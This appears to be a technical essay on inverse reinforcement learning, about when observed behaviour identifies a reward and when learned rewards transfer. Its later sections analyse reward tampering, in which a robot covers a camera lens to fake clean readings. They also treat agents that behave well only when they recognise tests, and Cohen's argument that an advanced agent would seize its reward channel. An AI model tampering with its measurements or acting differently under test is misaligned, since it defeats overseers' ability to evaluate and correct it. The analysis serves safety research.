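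Later researchers often found that AIRL transferred poorly to new environments. Many of them had replaced its original training algorithm with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the poor transfer to this change. They calculate that a reward learned with soft actor-critic contains an extra term, the average of log π(a'|s') at the next step, which depends on the training policy and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment. They propose learning the reward with an algorithm without an entropy bonus and using soft actor-critic only afterwards, in the new environment.

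### When the dynamics are random

Step 3 of the proof has a gap when actions have random effects, because the averages can then be equal while f varies. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single state, so equal averages do mean equal values of f. The theorem as stated does not exclude random effects, and *f-IRL* (2020), which adopts the theorem for its own algorithm, calls the linking condition mild.

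Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the linking condition is not enough. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability one third, and the outer two are absorbing. All three are linked, but the learned reward may differ from the true one by more than a constant. They replace the linking condition with the requirement that P − I have rank n − 1, where P is the transition matrix averaged over the demonstrator's actions, I is the identity matrix, and n is the number of states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. The designer usually can't check this requirement because the dynamics are unknown, but Zhang and colleagues expect real environments to meet it, since noise and complexity rarely leave exact linear relationships.

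Averaging over the demonstrator's actions, however, discards the comparison between actions on which step 3 rests. A test that keeps it follows directly from step 2. In each state, pick one action and subtract its next-state probabilities from those of every other action. Stack all these differences as the rows of a matrix M. Step 3 then requires

Mf = 0.

Each row of M sums to zero, so constant functions always solve this equation, and the rank of M is at most n − 1. If the rank is n − 1, there are no other solutions, and the data identify the state reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some non-constant f also solves the equation, and step 2 turns f into a second state reward that fits the same behaviour but differs from the true one by more than a constant.

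This explains the success on random problems. With 16 states and 4 actions, M has 48 rows, and if the probabilities are random, its rank is almost certainly 15. In a designed environment, many of the rows may be copies or combinations of one another.

### Which environments identify the reward

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the environment instead of the reward. They ask when behaviour identifies a reward that depends on state and action, up to a constant. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy over a fixed, known number of steps. The fixed end helps identify the reward because shaping then leaves a term that depends on the final state and changes behaviour.

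With deterministic dynamics and one starting state, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Observing enough trajectories therefore reveals every trajectory's total, up to a common constant. Without discounting, recovering the individual rewards from these totals means solving a system of linear equations with one row per trajectory, one column per state-action pair, and entries that count visits. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the agent can get from any pair to any other, a long enough horizon identifies the rewards if and only if the lengths of all cycles have no common divisor above 1. A single action that leaves the agent where it is meets this condition, so the paper suggests that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its route through a maze should let the mouse stay still.

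Randomness weakens this result as well. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state gives 10 more reward than the others. The demonstrator can do nothing to visit that state more often, so it acts at random, just as it would under a constant reward. Kim and colleagues leave random dynamics as an open problem. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to them under two conditions. First, there must be some time at which the agent could be in any state, since nothing can identify the reward of a state it never reaches. Second, the vectors of expected discounted visits to each state, one for each possible action sequence, must span n dimensions.

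All these theorems identify a number for each state or state-action pair. If the cheese and its smell are always in the same corner of the maze, they belong to the same state, and we can't tell from that state's number which of them the mouse is after.

### The covered camera

None of these papers discusses sensors, so what follows is a derivation. The rewards in the dirty room are payments on arrival, whereas Fu and colleagues' rewards are payments for the current state. The difference is harmless, because

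γR(s') = R(s) + [γR(s') − R(s)],

and the bracket is potential shaping with Φ = R. Up to a factor of 0.9, the two forms are therefore equivalent under any dynamics. As payments for being in D, C and T, the outcome reward is (0, 1, 0) and the measurement reward is (0, 1, 1). Both depend only on the state, so the restriction excludes neither.

The guarantee fails at the linking condition. In the training room, D is linked to C, because cleaning can lead to either, but no state leads to both T and something else. The matrix M has only one row that isn't zero, cleaning minus waiting in D:

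(−0.8, 0.8, 0).

The matrix has rank 1, but identification requires rank 2. The row requires f(D) = f(C) but does not constrain f(T). Setting f(T) = −10, the potential from the shaping test, turns the outcome reward into the measurement reward.

T never appears in footage of this room, so if an AIRL classifier were trained on that footage, g(T) would depend on how its neural network happened to extrapolate. If we delete T, the remaining states satisfy the linking condition, but "all dynamics" in the theorem then means all dynamics on D and C, which excludes the dynamics of the second building.

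### A noisy camera whose states are all linked

The camera with fixed error rates is a harder case for the theorem, because training visits all four states, one for each combination of room and reading. Taking the action "clean" in a dirty room can lead to any of the four, so they are all linked. Zhang and colleagues' condition also holds, because a demonstrator who sometimes cleans ends up in a clean room permanently, and P − I then has rank 3.

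But the camera's fixed error rates allow very little variety in the transitions. The transition matrices of the three actions contain only these rows.

| Effect of the action on the room | Clean, reads clean | Clean, reads dirty | Dirty, reads clean | Dirty, reads dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly dirty | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Clean with probability 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

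The last row is 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. Any other action that affects only the room would also give a mixture of those two rows, so the transition matrices cannot have rank above 2, however many actions the robot has. The differences between actions are all multiples of the first row minus the second, so M has rank 1, but identification requires rank 3.

The same count rules out identification under Cao and colleagues' criterion for a fixed horizon. From a single starting state, every vector of expected visits is a linear combination of that state's indicator vector and the two basic rows, so these vectors span at most three dimensions, but there are four states.

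The freedom this leaves includes the pair in question. Take the measurement reward and subtract 0.2 + 0.7 × the outcome reward. In the order of the table's columns, the difference is

(0.1, −0.9, 0.8, −0.2).

The difference between the two rewards averages 0 over the readings, whether the room is clean or dirty, because the rewards differ only by next-state redistribution. If f is minus this difference, the average of f(s') is always 0, and step 2 gives back exactly the difference. These two state-only rewards therefore produce the same behaviour in an environment whose states are all linked, even though they differ by more than a constant.

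The learned reward also fails to transfer. In the earlier example where "cover" smears the lens in deployment, the two rewards lead to different policies, even though the four states are the same and only the dynamics have changed. Fu and colleagues' theorem, as stated, would rule this out.

Noise in the readings does not remove the ambiguity here, although Zhang and colleagues expect noise to prevent exact linear relationships, because no action influences the noise separately from the room. An action that changed the error rates would add an independent row, but more footage would only make the estimates of the 0.9 and 0.2 rates more precise.

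### What a restriction would have to specify

To separate the two rewards, a restriction would have to refer to the room. Suppose the designer allows only rewards that depend solely on whether the room is clean. In the covered-camera example, T must then have the same reward as D. This fixes f(T), so the footage identifies the outcome reward up to a constant. With the noisy camera, the same restriction leaves 0.7 times the outcome reward, again up to a constant.

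The designer could equally have allowed only rewards that depend on the reading. T must then get the same reward as C, and the footage identifies the measurement reward just as precisely. Both restrictions fit the training data perfectly, so the data can't show which is right. Either result is correct only if the true reward belongs to the permitted class, as Skalse and Abate require. This condition can also fail less obviously, when the true reward depends on both features. For example, a building manager may want clean rooms and a working security camera, and a class of rewards that depend only on the room excludes that reward.

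The definition of the state also matters. Fu and colleagues' maze is a simulation, which supplies the position of the point mass directly. If a robot's only input is the camera image, C and T look the same, and any reward computed from the current image must be the same for both. Restricting the reward to the current image would exclude the outcome reward and keep the measurement reward.

Someone therefore has to know, for each feature of the state, whether people want it for its own sake or only as a sign of something else. With one room and one camera, the engineer who installed the camera can tell. If the state is a list of numbers inside a neural network, the engineer would first have to find out which numbers, if any, track the room even when the camera is wrong.

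## Choosing training environments that separate the two rewards

Moving a robot to another building can sometimes show an engineer whether it pursues an outcome or the camera readings used to measure that outcome. If the camera in the new building is within the robot's reach, only a robot that pursues the readings will cover the lens.

Each environment has its own set of rewards that fit the robot's behaviour there. If the robot has the same reward in every environment, that reward must belong to all of these sets, so the rewards that remain possible after several environments are those in the intersection of the sets.

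### Intersecting the sets of rewards

Amin and Singh develop this idea for optimal demonstrators and rewards that depend only on the state. The rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior in one environment form a region bounded by linear inequalities, as we saw for the training room. A second environment adds its own inequalities, which can shrink that region.

The training room requires only that r_C ≥ r_D. Suppose r_C is strictly larger, and shift and scale the rewards so that r_D = 0 and r_C = 1. The reward for T, r_T, is then the only unknown. In the second building, cleaning is worth 9.76 and covering is worth 10r_T, so a robot that cleans there must have r_T ≤ 0.976, and one that covers must have r_T ≥ 0.976. The outcome reward has r_T = 0 and the measurement reward has r_T = 1, so observing an optimal robot in this building separates them. This only bounds r_T, however, since a robot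 that cleans could have r_T = 0.9 or r_T = −1000.

Amin and Singh use a maze to show how observing an agent in more environments helps identify its reward. The agent always takes a shortest path to a cell x, and some of those paths run through a cell y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is worth a little too and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. In one of the mazes made by moving the walls, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding too.

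An experimenter who can choose any dynamics needs very few environments to identify the reward. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament to find the best state, and use a similar tournament in which the losers advance to find the worst. They then give the agent two actions in each remaining state. One keeps the agent there, and the other leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The agent's choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble, and adjusting α halves the uncertainty each time. This search can run on all states at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε.

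For the dirty room, the experimenter would start the robot in T and offer it an even gamble between C and D. A robot that pursues clean rooms would take the gamble, and one that pursues readings would stay in T. If r_T lies between 0 and 1, seven such choices narrow it to an interval of width 1/128. But a room that cleans itself half the time seems hard to build, and Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic.

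They therefore also study an experimenter who has to pick from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the set of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. Because later experiments tend to remove less volume than earlier ones, the algorithm's performance can be bounded. If the best possible strategy can remove a certain volume with n experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the total volume.

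In simulations, the experimenter builds walls in a 10 × 10 grid where one cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. Even with the best single maze and the best settings for the learning rule, the largest error in any cell's estimated reward stayed above 5.

### Two noisy demonstrators

An optimal demonstrator yields inequalities. A noisy one yields equations, and two environments may then be enough. Cao and colleagues showed, as described earlier, that a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy reveals its reward up to an arbitrary function of states. Suppose two such demonstrators share one reward but face different dynamics, different discounts or both. Another reward fits both of them only if its difference from the true reward can be written as a shaping term in each environment:

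w(s) − γ × (average of w(s')) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average of w̃(s'))

for every state and action. The left side uses the discount and dynamics of one environment, and the right side those of the other. Constant functions always solve these equations. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if every solution has w or w̃ constant, and in that case the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

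With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition should hold as long as the actions have varied enough effects. It is awkward to check in this form, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it to computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one row of coefficients for each state-action pair, with n columns for w and n for w̃. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The rank is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

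Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use, for another purpose, an example that can be worked out by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, and a discount factor of 0.9. In environment A, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In environment B, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + δ, where δ is small.

| State and action | w(0) | w(1) | w̃(0) | w̃(1) |
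|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 0, action 0 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 − 0.9δ | −0.675 + 0.9δ |
| state 0, action 1 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| state 1, action 0 | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |
| state 1, action 1 | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

The top left entry, for example, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325. If δ = 0, the rows come in identical pairs and the rank is 2, but identification requires 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Identification fails here because no action has any effect, so both demonstrators choose at random whatever the two states are worth. For any δ above 0, subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 0, −0.9δ, 0.9δ), which isn't a combination of the other rows, so the rank is 3 and the condition holds.

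Rolland and colleagues found that randomly generated pairs of environments easily pass the rank test. With 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. A grid of 100 cells with two different levels of random drift also passed.

They also consider two demonstrators who face the same dynamics and differ only in their discount. Here the reward is identifiable exactly when the matrix M from the previous section, which lists how the actions differ in their effects, has rank n − 1. In the training room, M has rank 1 rather than the required 2, so watching a patient robot and an impatient one there wouldn't identify the reward.

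### How much identification a deployment requires

Identifying a reward up to a constant is a demanding requirement, but it is necessary to guarantee exact transfer across a broad range of deployments. Call a set of dynamics full-dimensional if it contains some dynamics together with all sufficiently small changes to their transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report, from their 2023 work, that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer exactly to every member of such a set if and only if it is identified up to a constant. One demonstrator can't identify the reward this precisely when the rewards are unrestricted, so exact transfer can't be guaranteed even in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the training dynamics.

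A designer who knows which environment the robot will be used in may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with demonstrators in two environments produces an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing a demonstrator in the third would rule out no more rewards. They test this in a grid world where the wind direction is part of the state. The agent cannot affect the wind, and they prove that such a variable prevents identification with any number of demonstrators. After four demonstrators under different wind distributions, additional demonstrators added no information, and the learned reward produced an optimal policy under a wind distribution that no demonstrator had faced.

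The same distinction matters for the dirty room. Suppose the training room is paired with a second room where "cover" only sometimes works and everything else is unchanged. By my calculation, the matrix in the rank condition then has rank 4, one short of the 5 required for three states. The remaining shaping terms have the same potential in D and T and a different one in C. The difference between the measurement reward and the outcome reward isn't one of them, because it requires a potential of 0 in D and −10 in T. The two rooms therefore separate this pair of rewards without identifying the reward. If the second room also has worn brushes, so that "clean" succeeds less often, the rank rises to 5.

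### Why the rank condition is not enough

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly, but no observer does with a finite number of demonstrations. This matters in the two-state example, where the rank is 3 whether δ is 0.5 or 0.0001.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the true reward be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and suppose that the observer has learned the opposite reward, −1 in state 1. In environment A both rewards lead to random choices, so the wrong one fits perfectly. In environment B it fits almost perfectly if δ is small. If δ = 0.01, avoiding action 0 in state 0 gains about 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009, because state 1 is worth about 1 more than state 0. A demonstrator with λ = 1 then chooses action 1 about 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent under the opposite reward. An observer would need about 50,000 choices for those figures to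 differ by even two standard errors.

Using the wrong reward in a third environment gives a loss of about 4.81. The formula printed for this environment seems to contain an error, since it gives a loss of only about 1.1. The published figure matches dynamics in which state 1 is absorbing and the agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1. Under those dynamics, the agent with the wrong reward stays in state 0 about 96 per cent of the time. The best attainable value, including the bonus for random choices, is about 16.2.

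Cao and colleagues had already noted that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the policies don't become large errors in the reward. Errors in the dynamics matter too, because a tiny perturbation can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer test for estimated dynamics, which applies when the transition matrices are accurate to within ε. The second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from losing rank, must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount, where k is the number of actions. For three actions and a discount of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.2ε.

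### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no answer with an angle. The shaping terms that one environment leaves undetermined form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. Two environments give two such planes. If the angle between them is small, a reward can lie close to both planes and still be far from where they meet.

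Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only over directions perpendicular to those already used. For two environments, the first angle is always 0 because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is above 0 exactly when the rank condition holds.

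In the two-state example, θ₂ is about 0.37 degrees at δ = 0.01 and about 36 degrees at δ = 0.75, the largest value possible. The rank is the same in both cases.

Their theorem for two demonstrators supposes that each one is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The loss under any dynamics whatever is then at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the form of the demonstrators' randomness. Going from 36 degrees to 0.37 makes this bound about 9,000 times weaker.

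For a single demonstrator, they bound the loss under new dynamics by

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)},

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and the new dynamics. So a designer with two training environments wants a large angle between them, and a designer with one wants a small angle between training and deployment. The factor D² plays the same role as the limit on the size of rewards in the earlier discussion of changed dynamics. If candidate rewards can be arbitrarily large, a small angle guarantees nothing.

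These bounds are of little use as numerical estimates. When demonstrators maximise reward plus entropy, the bound for two of them contains the factors k^(2 + H) and exp(2RH/λ), where H = 1/(1 − γ) and R is the largest reward. With three actions, a discount of 0.9, and R and λ both 1, those two factors alone multiply to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe a worst case. They also assume that every policy visits every state with a minimum frequency, which isn't true of T in the training room unless some runs start there.

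Their experiments support the qualitative claim. An agent moves through a grid where wind can push it one cell further. One demonstrator faces a north wind and the other an east wind, with the same probability of a push, which ranges from 1 to 100 per cent. Stronger wind increases θ₂, and it brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions' directions swapped.

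### Choosing the next environment

Changing a simulator's friction or moving a few walls is often easier than collecting demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm for this situation. The algorithm assumes a fixed list of available dynamics, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator that maximises reward plus entropy.

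1. In a warm-up phase, the algorithm goes through the list in turn and requests demonstrations in each environment, until it has a usable first estimate of the reward.
2. For every environment on the list, it calculates how strongly the optimal policy there would respond to a small change in the reward, in each possible direction of change.
3. It compares this sensitivity with the information gathered so far, and requests the next demonstrations where the most sensitive direction is still poorly known.
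4. It updates the estimate and returns to step 2.

After n rounds, the worst loss over the listed environments is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. After the warm-up, this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. Taking turns throughout has a weaker guarantee, because it keeps collecting demonstrations in environments where there is nothing new to learn.

The bound has an extra term for any environment not on the list. This term covers directions of reward that matter in the new environment but are not revealed by any of the listed ones, and adding demonstrations does not reduce it.

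One set of experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, the experiments tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "even" lists, all pairs of dynamics differ by similar amounts. In the "uneven" lists, some dynamics are nearly identical and others are very different from the rest.

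| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain on the even lists comes just from using several environments. Choosing among them matters on the uneven lists, where taking turns did only slightly better than copying a policy.

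A second experiment used lists of 100 mazes with random walls. Active choice reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. But this was the version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

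### Buildings with the same sensor channel

None of these papers discusses sensors, so the rest has to be derived. The noisy camera from earlier reads a clean room as clean with probability 0.9 and a dirty one as clean with probability 0.2, whatever the robot does. A designer might collect demonstrations in a hundred buildings with different floors, brushes and rates of dirt, but install this camera in all of them.

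The theorems here require a reward on states and actions that stays the same across buildings, so we treat both rewards as functions of the current state, which the previous section showed to be harmless. Let d be the measurement reward minus (0.2 + 0.7 × the outcome reward). As we saw, d averages 0 over the readings whether the room is clean or dirty, so its average over next states is 0 after every action in all hundred buildings. If we set w = w̃ = d in the equations for two demonstrators, both averages vanish and both sides equal d(s). This solution isn't constant, so the condition fails. It fails for any number of buildings and any combination of discounts, because d always solves the equations.

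The measurement reward and the rescaled outcome reward are therefore exactly as hard to tell apart with a hundred buildings as with one, if all the buildings share one sensor channel. If the deployed robot can smear the lens, the error from choosing the wrong reward is part of the extra term in the active method's bound, which further demonstrations can't reduce. The exact camera gives the same result because the robot never enters T in any building where the camera hangs out of reach.

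Installing a worse camera in one building would help separate the two rewards, even if no action affects the camera. Suppose the new camera reads a clean room as clean with probability 0.8 and a dirty one as clean with probability 0.3, so the factor 0.7 becomes 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 that pursues readings then cleans a dirty room about 45 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent under the old camera, while one that pursues clean rooms stays at 57 per cent. The observer doesn't have to know β, only that it is the same in both buildings. An optimal robot would clean in all four cases, so its behavior would not show which reward it pursues.

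### Letting the robot reach the camera

A more direct experiment gives the robot some chance of covering the lens. Suppose "cover" leads from D to T with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. As noted earlier, an optimal robot that pursues readings then switches from cleaning to covering at p = 0.8. To derive this threshold, take a robot that keeps trying to cover the lens. Its value under the measurement reward is

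V = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × V, so V = 10p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The formula for a robot that keeps cleaning is the same, with 0.8 in place of p. Its value increases with p, so under the measurement reward covering is better than cleaning exactly when p exceeds 0.8. Under the outcome reward covering is never better. At p = 0.7 an optimal robot therefore cleans under either reward, and a designer who tests it there can't learn which reward it has.

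A noisy robot's behavior reveals which reward it has at much smaller values of p. For p up to 0.8, waiting in D is worth 8.78 under both rewards. Covering is worth 8.78 + 1.22p under the measurement reward and 8.78 − 8.78p under the outcome reward. These two values differ for every p above 0, so how often a Boltzmann-rational robot covers also differs. The table gives these frequencies for β = 1.

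| Chance p that covering works | Covers in D, pursuing clean rooms | Covers in D, pursuing readings | Optimal robot pursuing readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | 21.5% | cleans |
| 0.01 | 20.0% | 21.7% | cleans |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 23.6% | cleans |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 33.5% | cleans |
| 0.8 | 0.02% | 42.1% | either |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 45.7% | covers |

An observer would need roughly 2,400 choices in D to separate the two robots by two standard errors at p = 0.01, but only about 30 at p = 0.1. As with the nearly parallel planes, any positive p separates the rewards in principle, but when p is small it takes many choices to do so.

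A designer with a nearly optimal robot can lower the threshold instead of raising p. The threshold is 0.8 at any discount because cleaning works 80 per cent of the time. If worn brushes reduce that to 30 per cent, an optimal robot that pursues readings covers the lens as soon as p exceeds 0.3. Making the intended task harder therefore makes the test more revealing, much as the active method learned from unsolvable mazes.

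The threshold also depends on the cover staying in place. If the cover has more than about a 2.8 per cent chance of falling off at each step, and its fall returns the robot to D, an optimal robot that pursues readings prefers cleaning even at p = 1. Cleaning in a test with a flimsy cover is therefore weak evidence that the robot will clean when deployed with a sturdy one.

### Assumptions that can fail

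All of this assumes that the demonstrator has the same reward in every environment. Data from several people, or from a robot retrained between buildings, may violate this assumption, and the intersection can then be empty or contain only wrong rewards. The equations provide a partial check. Three states and three actions give nine equations, which at rank 5 leave four conditions that two policies must meet if a single reward explains both. If the policies fail these conditions, there is a mistake somewhere, but they could meet them and still come from two different rewards.

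The observer also has to know how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. Both Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extend their guarantees to demonstrators who depart from the assumed model, with an additional error that depends on how far from optimal the demonstrator is. In the covering experiment, the comparison between covering the lens and waiting is more robust than the others. Whatever β is, a robot that pursues readings covers the lens more often than it waits, while one that pursues clean rooms covers it less often than it waits. But a small penalty for climbing would be enough to change even this result. If each attempt to cover the lens lowers the robot's reward by 0.05, the penalty exceeds the gain of 1.22p whenever p is below about 0.04, and a robot that pursues readings then covers the lens less often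 than it waits.

The hardest assumption to check is that the agent acts in a test as it would in deployment. Suppose the robot can tell the two apart. The state then has to include a marker for "test" or "deployment", and every demonstration comes from states marked "test". A reward that equals the outcome reward in tests and the measurement reward in deployment fits all the data, whichever environments the designer chose. Deployment plays the same role here as T, the state that training never reaches, in the covered camera example.

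A robot's imperfect recognition of tests helps the designer only if its mistakes are independent. If a robot pursues readings and would cover the lens whenever it failed to notice a test, independently noticing each test with probability 0.9 would give it about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 50 tests without covering the lens. At 0.99, the chance would be about 61 per cent. If it recognises tests by something they all share, such as a simulator's flat lighting, fifty tests are no more likely to catch it than one.

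## When the training signal is itself the measurement

An engineer who lets a robot reach the camera can learn from the robot's behaviour which reward it pursues. If the robot is still in training and its reward comes from that camera, the robot also learns something about what its reward depends on.

### What covering the lens teaches the robot

Suppose "cover" works in training, as it does in the second building. The robot perceives the full state, including whether the room is clean, and a program gives it a reward of 1 for each clean reading. The robot considers two hypotheses: that the reward depends on whether the room is clean, and that it depends on the reading.

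| Transition | Reward received | Predicted if reward follows the room | Predicted if reward follows the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D → C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C → C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D → T | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T → T | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first arrival in T refutes the outcome hypothesis. Nothing the robot does can refute the measurement hypothesis, because the program computes every reward from a reading. Even a strong initial belief in the outcome hypothesis doesn't last long. Suppose the robot initially considers the outcome hypothesis a million times more likely than the measurement hypothesis and allows for a random error in one reward out of a hundred. After three steps with the lens covered, it will consider them about equally likely.

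The same thing happens with the noisy camera from earlier, without any tampering. If the robot perceives both the reading and the room, the reading predicts every reward exactly, while a clean room yields a reward of 1 only nine times in ten. After fifty steps in a clean room with five misreadings, the odds that reward depends on the reading rather than the room rise by a factor of about ten million.

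The robot can determine from these data what produces the reward but not what the designers want, because it can still attribute the 1 it receives in T to a faulty camera. What it does next depends on whether it treats the signal as its goal or as evidence about its goal.

### Whether a learner would run the test

A robot that never covers the lens never learns whether its reward follows the outcome or the camera's measurement of it. The argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, introduced in the first section, gives conditions under which an advanced agent would run such a test. In their main example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera passes the number to the agent as its reward. The "distal" model is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" model is that it equals the number the camera sees. The two models predict different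 rewards if the agent puts a sheet of paper with another number in front of the box. Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times, and has to find out early in each game what earns points.
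2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start. This assumption fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games.
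4. The test is cheap.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably take over the process that provides its reward, and an advanced agent would find a way to do it.
6. An advanced agent beats less capable opponents, here the people who would try to stop it.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the two models and then pursue what the camera sees. Whether an outcome reward and a measurement reward are interchangeable depends only on these four. The last two assumptions are what make the result catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that such an agent could always use more energy to protect its camera, which would put it in competition with people for all usable energy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the conclusion that tampering together with self-preservation, "if feasible", maximises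 reward.

We can use the dirty room to put numbers on assumptions 2 to 4, though the calculation is not Cohen's. In the second building the cover stays on for good, so the robot cannot undo the test. Covering the lens is worth 10 if the reward follows the reading and 0 if it follows the room, while cleaning is worth 9.76 either way. A rational robot therefore covers the lens only if it is already more than 97.6 per cent sure that the reward follows the reading.

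Now make the test cheap. The cover comes off when the robot lets go, which takes one step and returns it to D. Dust also settles, so a clean room gets dirty again with probability 0.2 at each step. A robot that cleans whenever it can now arrives in a clean room 80 per cent of the time, from D and from C alike, and earns 0.8 per step on average. If the reading counts, holding the cover in place earns 1 per step. If the room counts, the robot finds out at once and has lost only two steps. With w as the robot's initial probability that the reading counts, testing is worth it when

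w + (1 − w) × 0.8γ² > 0.8.

| Discount γ | Total from cleaning | Total from covering, if the reading counts | Smallest w at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.999 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The robot loses reward on the test only once, but if the measurement hypothesis is true, it gains reward on every later step. A patient robot therefore runs the test even if it thinks the hypothesis very unlikely. This is why Cohen expects an agent that cares only about its next few rewards to be safer. Many learning algorithms also try random actions, and a robot that uses one of them will sooner or later cover the lens without comparing the possible loss and gain.

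### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent could avoid this by using the reward only as evidence about what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* analyses how far this helps. Its model adds a corruption function to the Markov decision process. In each state s, the function maps the true reward to the observed reward, the only one the agent sees. In the dirty room, the function leaves the reward unchanged in D and C and changes it from 0 to 1 in T.

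If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1 minus the original and a different corruption function produces the same observations. In the mirror image of the dirty room, the designers want dirty rooms and the camera is right only in T.

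An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the second. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible in the first world. The agent's loss there is M − G. In the second world the highest possible total is t − m, so its loss is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two losses sum to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

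The theorem holds unless the possible corruption is limited. One way to limit it is to assume that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small ε, as in the bounds on loss above, but the paper rejects this assumption because all of its examples violate it. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper instead assumes that some states, such as those in the laboratory, are known to be safe, and that at most q of the others are corrupt.

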